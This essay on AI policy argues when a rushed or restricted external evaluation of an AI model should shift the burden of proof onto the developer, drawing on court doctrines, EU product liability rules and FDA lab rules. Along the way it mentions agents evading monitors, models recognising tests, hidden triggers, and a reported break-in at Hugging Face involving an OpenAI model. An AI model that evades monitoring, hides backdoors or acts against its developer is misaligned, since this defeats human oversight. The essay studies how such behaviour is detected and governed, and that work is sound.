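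Unlike judges assessing cross-examination, evaluators can sometimes calculate whether they have enough time to test a claim. If a developer claims that its agents misbehave less than once in 1,000 runs, and the evaluator has time for only 300, it cannot confirm the claim by testing, however skilled it is. When the question is open-ended, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developer, evaluators have no such formula and have to rely on judgement, as courts do.

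### Can anyone prove the harm afterwards?

This premise is much weaker for AI than for trials. An alibi witness whom the lawyer never looked for may have died by the time of the appeal, but a stored model stays the same. A second team can test the same version for longer and check whether the first team missed something, though both may miss the same thing. The Hugging Face investigators did roughly this with transcripts, and on later visits they found how much they had missed in the first two days.

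Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. Cen and colleagues point out that a developer may update or retire a model, so that nobody can study the version that misbehaved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had already shut down the main model. More often the evidence still exists, but the developer won't let anyone re-examine it. The premise therefore holds mainly where the developer has prevented a second evaluation or failed to keep the evidence needed for it.

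### Who controls the conditions?

The argument for shifting the burden of proof fits AI evaluation better than it fits most criminal cases. In David Washington's case, the appeals court gave two reasons for making defendants show that a lawyer's mistakes had put them at a disadvantage. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted them, the government was not directly responsible for the mistakes, and the defendant might have easier access to evidence of them than the prosecution. When a developer cuts an evaluation short, both reasons favour putting the burden on the developer, because it is responsible for the deadline and holds the logs and models that would show what the evaluator missed. The developer also sets the timetable while wanting to launch the product, whereas in a trial the timetable is set by a judge, who isn't the prosecutor.

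Some limits on evaluators resemble orders or rules that stop a lawyer from doing one part of the job more than they resemble a short deadline. The U.S. Supreme Court lists several examples: one judge barred a defendant from consulting his lawyer during an overnight break, another refused to hear a closing argument, and one state required defendants who wanted to testify to do so before their other witnesses. In each case, the state took a decision away from the lawyer, however good the lawyer was. The appeals court in Washington's case counted this kind of interference among the few situations in which a defendant need not make a special showing of harm. OpenAI's list of employees whom Apollo Research may interview is a mild version, since Apollo can propose more names but OpenAI decides.

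Defenders and evaluators can also both depend on people they may have to displease. According to Primus, judges often press public defenders to get through cases quickly and sometimes punish them for filing motions. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back can feel similar pressure even without being punished.

But an evaluator's lack of control over the conditions isn't enough to shift the burden of proof. In Harrison Cronic's case, the Supreme Court refused to presume harm merely because something outside the lawyer's control had held him back. Some problems are outside the developer's control too. An evaluator may have too few staff, or the model may recognise the tests. Readers should trust the resulting report less, but it would be odd to hold those defects against a developer that had offered plenty of time and access.

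### Where trials and evaluations differ

A defence lawyer is supposed to take sides. American trials rest on the idea that the truth comes out when both sides argue forcefully, and the U.S. Supreme Court cited earlier opinions that a defence lawyer must act as an advocate, independent of the government and able to oppose it. An evaluator that argued every model was dangerous would be useless, because readers would know its conclusion in advance. This difference weakens the case for a presumption, because a neutral evaluator can write that it would probably have missed the danger, and that disclaimer partly removes the need for one. A presumption is more useful when the evaluator is too dependent on the developer to be candid.

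Courts also presume harm to protect a person from a state that can imprison or execute him. A company that has to postpone a launch loses money, and if a regulator applies the presumption, it benefits the state. These differences are a good reason not to copy the conclusive form of the presumption, but a weaker objection to a rebuttable one. Drug companies bear the burden of proof from the start, even though patients have no constitutional right at stake.

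A court can overturn a conviction and hold another trial, though it can't give back the years in prison. A developer that lets people download a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, can't recall the copies. It can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with it. This favours presuming harm before release, when waiting can still help. Louisiana's rule for overloaded public defenders, which applied before trial, is therefore a better precedent than the rules for appeals.

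The last difference, that an evaluation can often simply be repeated, cuts both ways. It makes a presumption less necessary, because a second team can find out what the first one missed. It also makes the presumption cheaper, because a developer that loses under it may need only another few weeks of testing. Let *q* be the probability that a model is dangerous despite a clean report, *d* the chance that a repeat evaluation would find the danger, *L* the loss it would prevent, and *C* the cost of testing and delay. Ignoring false alarms, the repeat is worth doing if:

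*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*

In the invented example of a weak evaluation, *q* was about 8.6%. If a proper repeat costs $20 million and has a 90% chance of finding the danger, it is worth the money when the loss it could prevent exceeds about $260 million. A model that might help someone start an epidemic could easily cause a loss that large. If a model's worst plausible failure is giving bad tax advice to a few thousand people, the developer should probably be left alone.

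### If 25 days was enough for Cronic's lawyer

Cronic's inexperienced lawyer had 25 days to prepare, and the Supreme Court still refused to presume harm. A developer could fairly ask why a week is too short for a skilled team of evaluators.

The Court's main reason for tolerating a short preparation doesn't apply to most AI testing. The Court reasoned that the defence only had to respond to the government's case. Even if Cronic's lawyer had said nothing, the prosecutors would still have had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. If evaluators find nothing, however, the developer can usually release the model without convincing anyone else. The evaluators' task is closer to that of the government's investigators, since they have to find the evidence themselves, and the model may be hiding it.

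The comparison holds for some reviews. When METR checks the argument in a risk report that Anthropic has already written and organised, its position is much like that of Cronic's lawyer with the sorted bank records, and 25 days may be plenty.

Cronic's case is also a reason not to base a presumption on a number of days alone. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that, under the appeals court's approach, courts would have to overturn a conviction even if the lawyer's work had been flawless. A rule that rejected every evaluation shorter than 20 days would have the same fault, since a team with short runs and enough computers may need only a week.

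A decision-maker also should not give much weight to an evaluator's polite remark that it had enough time. During his trial, Cronic told the judge that he was satisfied with his lawyer. He later produced a statement from a psychologist who had advised him to praise the lawyer, who seemed to lack confidence.

The comparison therefore supports a fairly narrow presumption. If no competent evaluator could have tested a claim under the conditions, people should presume that a clean report is not useful evidence about that claim. If the conditions were merely poor, the legal cases give little reason to presume that the evaluation was harmed. In neither situation do the cases justify presuming that the model itself is dangerous.

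### When a party destroys or withholds evidence

Other legal doctrines deal more directly with a company that controls the evidence about its own product. Adverse inference allows a judge or jury to draw unfavourable conclusions against a party that doesn't produce evidence. Courts can also punish a party for spoliation, the destruction of evidence.

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a company's agents have been evading its monitors, and the company refuses to share the usage logs. Under an adverse inference, the decision-maker could assume that the logs support the suspicion. Unlike the comparison with defence lawyers, this wouldn't require anyone to show that the whole evaluation was hopeless. The inference covers only what the withheld logs would have shown, so the refusal wouldn't count as evidence that the model can design a pathogen.

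Cen and colleagues would even let a company that thinks secrecy is vital choose to withhold the evidence and accept the inference. That seems a fair way to protect trade secrets, provided the company can't also tell the public that outsiders found nothing wrong.

Adverse inference works less well for evidence that no longer exists. In US federal civil cases, a court may presume under Rule 37(e) that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them. A developer that deleted an old version of a model in a routine clean-up would probably avoid that presumption. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cen and colleagues cite research on how little such remedies can achieve once information is gone. Requiring developers to keep models and logs for a set period would do more good than arguing afterwards about why they were lost.

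The inference also doesn't suit a short deadline. A developer that gave an evaluator three days may not have withheld any documents, and a decision-maker can't say what the evaluator would have found on a fourth day.

### The European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out when people can claim compensation for defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an older product can also come under the new rules if someone substantially modifies or updates it after that date. This matters for models that developers keep changing.

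Suppose an AI agent deletes a woman's family photographs and she sues the developer. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She can't see inside the agent, but if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

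If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the agent was defective. It must do the same if she shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the loss. If the case is too technical for her to prove without excessive difficulty even after full disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as she shows that what she asks it to presume is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

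This approach handles secrecy better than the comparison with defence lawyers does, because the developer can first hand over the evidence and faces a presumption if it refuses. The claimant also gets help with complexity, but must bring some evidence of her own. A rushed evaluation wouldn't trigger a presumption by itself. The time and access conditions in the EU's Code of Practice probably don't count as mandatory safety rules, because developers choose whether to sign it.

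Evaluations could still matter to the developer's defence. A developer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so it wouldn't be enough that the developer's chosen evaluator found nothing in a week if known methods would have found the defect in a month. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers this defence.

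The Directive's biggest limitation for AI safety is that it only compensates people after they have been harmed. It also covers only natural persons and excludes property used solely for professional purposes, so Hugging Face couldn't use it to claim for the break-in. National versions may differ. By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three member states that had written the rules into national law and twelve with drafts. The Finnish and Swedish proposals seemed to make it easier for claimants to show "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the requirement that all member states apply the same standard.

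### Presuming that an opaque system malfunctioned

Hiller and Sewell's *Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (2025) proposes that American courts presume a malfunction if an AI system is advanced, opaque, and used to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption. In a discrimination case, for example, an applicant rejected by hiring software would not have to find out how the software ranked her before the company had to explain the ranking. Hiller and Sewell apply the idea to disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

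Their presumption depends on who can explain the system, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether an evaluator's conditions were bad enough to trigger it, which was the difficulty with the 25 days in Cronic. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan makes a related proposal to add a malfunction doctrine, like the one in product liability, to negligence law for foundation models (large models that can do many different tasks).

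For evaluation, though, opacity is too broad a trigger, because nearly every frontier model is opaque, including those that outsiders have examined carefully. A developer gains nothing by allowing a thorough outside evaluation unless it helps to rebut the presumption. The proposal also concerns decisions about individuals, so it would not cover a model that helps a terrorist without making a decision about anyone.

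### Privatization of proof

An outsider may need evidence to justify a request for more evidence. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", in which a private company controls the evidence, demands that others justify their requests for it, and withholds what they would need to do so.

Their best example is TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA for criminal cases. Courts refused to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties disputed it. A California court accepted published studies and expert testimony instead. A New Jersey court granted access after noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven such studies it examined. The defence there was also lucky that a court in an earlier case had ordered the release of a similar program's code. An audit of that code had found an undocumented design choice that could overstate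 the likelihood of guilt. Without that earlier disclosure, the defence would have struggled to explain why it needed to see TrueAllele's code.

An embedded evaluator can be in the same position if it has to justify a request for test results that nobody has told it about. The comparison with defence lawyers helps little here, because it applies mainly after the work has gone wrong. Cen and colleagues propose a test that a judge can apply while there is still time to get the evidence.

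The judge first compares what each side has, including models, data, documents, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The request goes further only if the requester can't prove its claim now but could do so with the company's level of access. The judge then asks whether:

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access

The baseline is the least access the requester needs to reproduce the basic elements of its legal claim. The company can offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, if it would be just as useful for proving the claim and its balance of benefit and risk would be no worse.

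Before a release there is usually no lawsuit, but the developer's safety claim could supply the baseline. Suppose the least access that would let an evaluator test a claim has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 5, in arbitrary units, so the baseline ratio is 2. A request to read internal logs, with a benefit of 12 and a risk of 4, would pass because its ratio is 3. A request to take home a copy of the weights, with a benefit of 15 and a risk of 50, would fail because its ratio is 0.3. In practice the numbers would be guesses, and the two sides would surely guess differently, but they would at least be arguing about a particular kind of access and its purpose.

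One part of the test shouldn't carry over to release decisions. Under that part, a request fails if the requester couldn't prove its claim even with everything the company has. In a lawsuit, this spares the company a pointless search. But if even the developer, with all its records, can't tell whether a model is safe, that is a reason to be more careful about releasing it.

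## When should an inadequate evaluation shift the burden to the developer?

Suppose a regulator can stop a release, and the developer submits a clean report from an evaluation done under poor conditions. The regulator could disregard the report. It could require the developer to produce more evidence, such as logs from the developer's own tests. It could go further and require the developer to persuade it that the model is safe. Or it could presume the model is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

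People call all of these "shifting the burden", but they can lead to different decisions on the same evidence. Suppose a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the evaluation. If critics have to show that danger is more likely than not, disregarding the report makes no difference, and the developer releases the model. If the developer has to produce its logs, it loses by withholding them, but once it hands them over, it can release the model unless the logs make danger more likely than not. If the developer has to persuade the regulator that the chance of danger is below 5%, it can't release the model until it does. If the regulator presumes the model unsafe, it treats a model that is 90% likely to be safe as dangerous, and might also order the developer to stop using it internally.

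### What follows from the evidence alone

A clean report from an evaluation that had almost no chance of detecting a danger barely changes the probability that the danger exists. This is true whether the developer cut the time or the evaluator's staff fell ill, so the report can be disregarded even if nobody is at fault. Disregarding the report is the only decision that the evidence alone justifies.

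The effect of disregarding an inadequate evaluation depends on who already had the burden of proof. A drug company whose trial the FDA disregards may have its application rejected, because it already had to prove that the drug was safe. An AI developer that normally makes its own release decisions can proceed without the evaluation report. Anyone who wants the developer to do more has to give a reason beyond the evaluation's inadequacy.

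### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply?

One reason is cost. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, work out who should have to produce evidence if a court wants to spend as little as possible on the dispute. In their model, the party with the burden presents evidence only if it supports that party's case, and the other party stays silent. The accuser should therefore have the burden if:

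probability the accusation is true × accuser's cost of showing it < probability it is false × defendant's cost of showing that

If the chance of danger is 10%, outsiders should have to produce the evidence unless it would cost them more than nine times what it would cost the developer. Suppose the developer can extract and explain the relevant logs for $200,000. An outsider with employee-level access might do it for $400,000, so the burden stays with the outsider. An outsider with only black-box access might need $5 million of testing to establish the same thing, which is 25 times the developer's cost, so the developer should produce the logs. Poor access helps to justify shifting the burden of production because it raises the outsider's costs.

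Poor evaluation conditions can also be a sign that a model is dangerous. In Hay and Spier's example, 90% of people obey the law and the accuser's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's. The accuser keeps the burden unless what the court already knows is six times as likely if the defendant broke the law as if they obeyed it. If 90% of models are safe, the evaluator's costs would normally have to be nine times the developer's to shift the burden. If developers also restrict evaluations of dangerous models twice as often as those of safe ones, a restriction lowers that threshold to 4.5 times.

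A higher starting probability also lowers the ratio. At 30% instead of 10%, outsiders' costs would need to be only 2.3 times the developer's. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and a count of incidents doesn't show what share of models are dangerous. But a regulator who believed the allegation would have reason to start above 10%.

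Hay and Spier assume that both sides know what the evidence contains and that it settles the question. AI developers often don't know whether their models are dangerous, and logs seldom settle the question. Hay and Spier also minimise the cost of the dispute without counting the damage from a wrong decision. So their analysis supports making the developer produce evidence, but it can't show that the developer should lose if the evidence is inconclusive.

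If a developer has reliable evidence and knows that silence will count against it, its silence suggests that the evidence is bad. A developer that hasn't been told this has little reason to spend money on an answer, so a regulator should announce the duty to answer before the evaluation starts.

### Control over the conditions

The developer usually sets the deadline and decides what the evaluator sees, so it can fix those conditions most easily. A duty to produce evidence may also make it prepare better, since a developer that expects to need its logs will probably keep them. Parisi, Pi and Guerra, in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law*, point out that rules on proof and disclosure can affect how much a company invests before an accident in having good evidence afterwards.

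Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute concerns how one party behaved, a court influences that behaviour most by putting the burden of proof on the other party. If that holds for AI, making critics prove danger might do more to make developers careful than making developers prove safety. But Sanchirico treats lawsuits as a way to influence conduct, while a regulator deciding on a release also has to find out about the model itself. Critics also couldn't meet the burden without access, so the developer would still have to open its records.

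### How much harm, and can anyone undo it?

A burden of persuasion needs a stronger reason, because it can keep a safe model off the market. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss if it is, and *B* the benefit of releasing it now instead of waiting. Roughly, release is worthwhile only if *p* is below *B*/*L*.

Suppose delaying release by a month would cost the developer and its users $50 million. If the worst plausible failure would cost $200 million, release makes sense when the probability of danger is below 25%. If it would cost $10 billion, the probability has to be below 0.5%. A model with a 10% chance of danger could be released in the first case without the developer having to persuade anyone. In the second case, someone has to bring that probability below 0.5% before release, and it is fair to ask the developer to do so because it wants to release the model.

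*L* is also larger if the developer can't withdraw the model later, as with one that people have downloaded.

US law has already gone beyond shifting the burden of production in disputes over patented manufacturing processes, where outsiders can't see how a company makes its product. According to *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a proposal about models trained on infringing material, Congress decided that shifting that burden alone was not enough.

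None of these reasons justifies presuming a model unsafe merely because the conditions were poor. That presumption makes more sense when a regulator asks for a particular record and the developer refuses without a good reason. The EU's product liability rules use it similarly, and the National Law Review quotes the rules' rationale that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person".

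### A graded rule

The following rule combines ideas from the court decisions on defence lawyers, the evaluators' own minimum conditions and a US regulation on laboratories that test drugs. No law or standard contains the rule, and nobody has tried it.

The laboratory regulation is the closest existing model. *Grounds for disqualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the FDA disqualify a laboratory that broke the rules if the violations damaged the validity of its studies and milder measures haven't worked or probably won't. Under *Actions upon disqualification* (eCFR), the agency can then check whether any drug application depends on one of that laboratory's studies. If one does, the FDA may presume the study unacceptable and may require the company to show that the laboratory's problems didn't affect it. If the company fails, the FDA ignores the data and may have grounds to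 withdraw an existing approval.

The FDA's presumption here is about the study, not about whether the drug is harmful, and a presumption for AI should take the same form. The regulation gives weaker support for acting after a single rushed evaluation, because the FDA must first find that the laboratory's failures damaged its work.

| Defect | What the decision-maker does with the clean report | What could change that |
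|---|---|---|
| No access relevant to the claim, pay that depends on the result, or a developer's veto over the conclusions | Disregards it | Only a new evaluation |
| Too few days, undisclosed ties, a large commercial tie even if disclosed, or major redactions | Presumes that it doesn't support the claim | The developer shows that the defect made no difference |
| Ordinary mistakes by the evaluator | Gives it the weight the work deserves | A critic shows a reasonable chance that the mistake changed the result |

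An evaluation with any of the defects in the top row can't be salvaged. An evaluator who never saw the relevant evidence couldn't have found the danger, and conclusions that the developer can rewrite are the developer's own. An evaluator may still write an honest report when the developer has a right to block publication, so that right belongs with major redactions, and the developer could rebut the presumption by giving the regulator every draft.

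The middle row covers defects that are sometimes harmless, such as a short deadline when the runs are also short, or redactions that remove only jailbreak instructions. A finding of danger still counts in every row.

If the report is inadequate, a developer that relied on it or caused the defect has to produce other evidence or arrange a new evaluation. The developer should have to persuade the regulator only if the possible harm is large or hard to undo. The regulator should presume danger only after an unexplained refusal, and only on the point the missing evidence concerns.

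Somebody other than the developer and the evaluator has to judge whether the evaluation conditions were adequate. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. They would let it revoke an auditor's accreditation and have the government approve its standards. Such a body could decide whether a report counts and leave the release decision to a regulator. Without a regulator, a company's board, an insurer or a large customer could apply the same rule, though only to its own decisions.

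To rebut the presumption, the developer needs evidence of how the defect affected the evaluation. It could have a second team repeat a sample of the tests, or show that the available hours were enough for the runs the claim required. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also recommends that developers disclose the full design of an evaluation, their reasons for thinking the results apply to real use, and the evidence that would overturn their conclusion. The last of these matters most, because a conclusion is hard to dispute or believe when the developer can't say what would overturn it.

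A defect in an evaluation can undermine one claim and leave another intact. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has a table of "defeaters", or reasons a safety case might be wrong. One is that the model might recognise the tests. The table rates this a serious problem for the argument that the model is unable to do harm, but irrelevant to the argument that the developer's controls would contain it. The paper also warns that an unresolved defeater shows where more evidence is needed and doesn't mean the case will fail. The presumption should work the same way and apply to each claim separately.

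The remedy should fix the evaluation's particular defect by providing more time, more access or a different evaluator. If the developer has already released the model, the regulator should reopen the decision, as the FDA can.

### Three days of black-box testing

A hypothetical developer claims that its agents evade monitoring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and cites an outside evaluation to justify release. The evaluator had three days of black-box access. It spent the first day getting its tools to work and the remaining 48 hours doing two-hour runs, ten at a time. None of the 240 runs showed evasion.

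Three days is short enough to raise the presumption, and the developer can't rebut it. Even with 240 clean runs, the evasion rate could be as high as 1 in 80. The evaluator also couldn't read reasoning traces, so it doesn't know how often the agents recognised a test.

The necessary 3,000 runs would take only five days, with 50 running at once. The developer should pay for them, provide the traces and hand over a sample of logs from its own use of the agents. If it plans to serve 200 business customers from its own servers, producing this evidence may be enough, and critics would then have to show what is wrong with the evidence. If it wants to let anyone download the model, it should also have to persuade the regulator.

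### A thorough review by a conflicted firm

Another firm tests the same claim for 12 weeks with excellent access. It does 5,000 runs, marks 60 transcripts as strange, decides that all 60 are harmless and issues a clean report. The developer pays it $3 million. The report doesn't mention that the firm's parent company earns $40 million a year from selling the developer's products.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is similar in some respects, though their business relationship was public. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A commercial tie that large should raise the presumption even if the evaluator discloses it.

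In the invented case, the quality of the testing is not in doubt, so repeating all of it would be wasteful. A second team with no ties should search the 5,000 transcripts again and judge the 60 strange ones without seeing the firm's verdicts. If it finds no evasion, the rate is at most about 1 in 1,700, and the developer has rebutted the presumption. If it finds one case, the upper limit on the rate is about 1 in 1,050, which still supports the claim. If it finds two, the limit is about 1 in 800, which is too high to support the claim.

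So two lenient decisions in 5,000 would have made the report misleading. But the firm's runs are still useful, because about 1,300 more runs without any evasion would bring the limit back to 1 in 1,000, and nobody would have to presume that the model is unsafe.

### An evaluator that wasted good access

The third developer has promised to add safeguards before releasing any model that can complete six of the ten stages of a simulated attack on a company network. It gives an evaluator 30 working days, a version of the model without safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it. The evaluator spends 14 days on public benchmarks that were in the model's training data and never tries fine-tuning. It concludes in its report that the model can complete four stages.

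Readers should trust this report about as little as one from an evaluator that wasn't allowed to fine-tune. But here the developer offered what the evaluator needed, so the burden should be on a critic to give a plausible reason why the mistake mattered, for example that fine-tuning added two stages to the score of a similar model.

A second team could then spend a week and $150,000 fine-tuning the stored model. If the model completes five stages, the evaluator's mistake made no difference to the decision. If it completes seven, the developer has to add the safeguards. The evaluator or a common fund should pay for the repeat evaluation, unless the developer chose an evaluator it knew to be careless. But the developer has to give the second team access. If it refuses, it becomes responsible for the gap in the evidence, and the presumption applies.

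If the claim had been about pathogens, the regulator might reasonably order the repeat at once because the possible harm would be so large, even though the developer had done nothing wrong.

### Would developers stop inviting evaluators?

Where evaluation is voluntary, a developer could escape a rule about poor evaluations by refusing to be evaluated at all. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", and the members decide when they are appropriate. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in admitted that they had worried about discouraging future invitations.

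The rule shouldn't treat a developer with no evaluation better than one with a poor evaluation. If either claims that its model is safe, the claim lacks independent support, and a regulator should ask both for evidence. But without a regulator, the only penalty is damage to the developer's reputation, and some companies would probably invite fewer outside evaluators. That would be a loss, because even a rushed test can find a flaw worth fixing. The rule should apply only when the developer uses the report to justify a decision or reassure the public. A developer that asks for two days of testing to find bugs, and describes it as only that, should face no presumption.

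### Could evaluators use the rule as leverage?

An evaluator could threaten to complain about its conditions unless the developer gave it a longer contract. It might also blame the developer for delays that the evaluator caused. To make this harder, an evaluator should have to object in writing when the problem occurs, while the developer can still fix it. It should also have no right to carry out the repeat evaluation, so that it can't earn a second fee by complaining about the first.

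The developer also needs a way to dispute claims that it hampered an evaluation. The European Union's product liability rules let defendants obtain evidence from the claimant if they can show that they need it. A developer could similarly ask for an evaluator's timesheets and error logs, which would show whether the team lost a week because the developer's systems were broken or because of problems with the team's own benchmarks. Evaluators would have to accept some scrutiny of their methods, but test questions that the developer shouldn't see would be protected.

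### What if the developer had good security reasons?

A developer may be right to withhold its weights from an evaluator, and a regulator shouldn't treat that as a sign of guilt. But the evidence is still missing, even if the developer had a good reason to withhold it. If examining the weights is the only way to tell whether a model has a hidden trigger, a report by an evaluator who never examined them can't support the claim that the model has none.

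A substitute is usually available, such as letting the evaluator run its analysis on the developer's servers. A developer that offers one has largely rebutted the presumption. But it shouldn't be able to satisfy the duty by sending millions of unsorted log entries. The EU rules let courts require evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the effort is proportionate, and an AI regulator would need the same power.

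If no secure method exists, the developer can make a narrower claim. It might say that its filters caught every known trigger in a month of tests, and a regulator could decide whether that was enough for the planned use.

### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a good reason to doubt it. Engineers traditionally list a system's hazards before it goes into operation. The paper argues that this is infeasible for AI, because some abilities and risks appear only in tests that resemble real use.

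A developer can still argue for a limited claim. The paper's examples include claims that a system is safe within certain boundaries, lacks a certain ability, or is no riskier than a comparable system. For instance, a regulator could require the developer of a hospital's scheduling assistant to persuade it that the assistant is no more likely to leak records than the software it replaces. The developer would not have to prove that the model could never do harm.

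Limited claims don't cover hazards that nobody has thought of. Someone who expects the worst harm to come from such hazards will think the graded rule too weak, and better evaluation conditions won't change their mind. The rule can stop a developer from presenting a poor evaluation as proof of safety, but people would still have to decide how much unknown risk to accept.

### Would it become a checklist?

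A developer could learn to satisfy every condition, for example by giving an evaluator exactly 20 days, a desk and a list of approved employees, while leaving the evaluator little chance of finding anything. Marks (2026) raises a similar concern about TEVV-Athlon, a draft AI evaluation framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The draft deliberately has no list of tests that every system must pass, but Marks warns that organisations may turn the framework itself into a checklist, and that completing a process doesn't mean they understand the evaluation.

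If the rule had no fixed points, the parties could argue about the conditions for months. The short list of defects that void a report should be fixed, since the parties can mostly check those from the contract. The middle category needs judgement, and the developer should have to show that the evaluation could have found the danger. Planting a few realistic flaws in a test version of the model and seeing whether the evaluator finds them would be a good way to do that. If the evaluator had 20 days and missed all the flaws, the report would be weak even if the evaluation met every condition on the checklist.

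### When evaluation is compulsory

If the law requires an evaluation, the developer can't avoid the rule by refusing to invite evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's position to that of inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, an AI developer with a voluntary arrangement can withdraw the evaluators' invitation after an awkward report.

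Compulsory evaluation can also remove many disputes about access. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented on draft EU rules for the European Commission's own evaluations of AI models. The draft let evaluators access model weights and the systems that host them, and gave them every level of access the developer's employees have. Under these rules, a developer that refused access would break a legal duty, so a regulator could penalise the refusal directly.

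But the developer would no longer be responsible for every poor condition. If officials choose the evaluator, set the timetable and send two people for a week because they have no more staff, the developer shouldn't have to prove that the week was enough. Readers should still discount the report, but the government should pay for the repeat and finish it by a fixed date. Without a deadline, officials could keep a model off the market indefinitely by running inadequate evaluations. The developer should also be able to appeal, because an official's wrongful complaint about conditions can do much more damage than one from an evaluator who depends on the developer's invitation.

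Even when evaluation is compulsory, the developer may still decide whether to release the model, and the graded rule then serves much the same purpose. If the law also requires approval before release, as with medicines, disregarding an inadequate report is usually enough. The developer can't release the model until it gets a valid evaluation, so the regulator doesn't need a special presumption against the developer.
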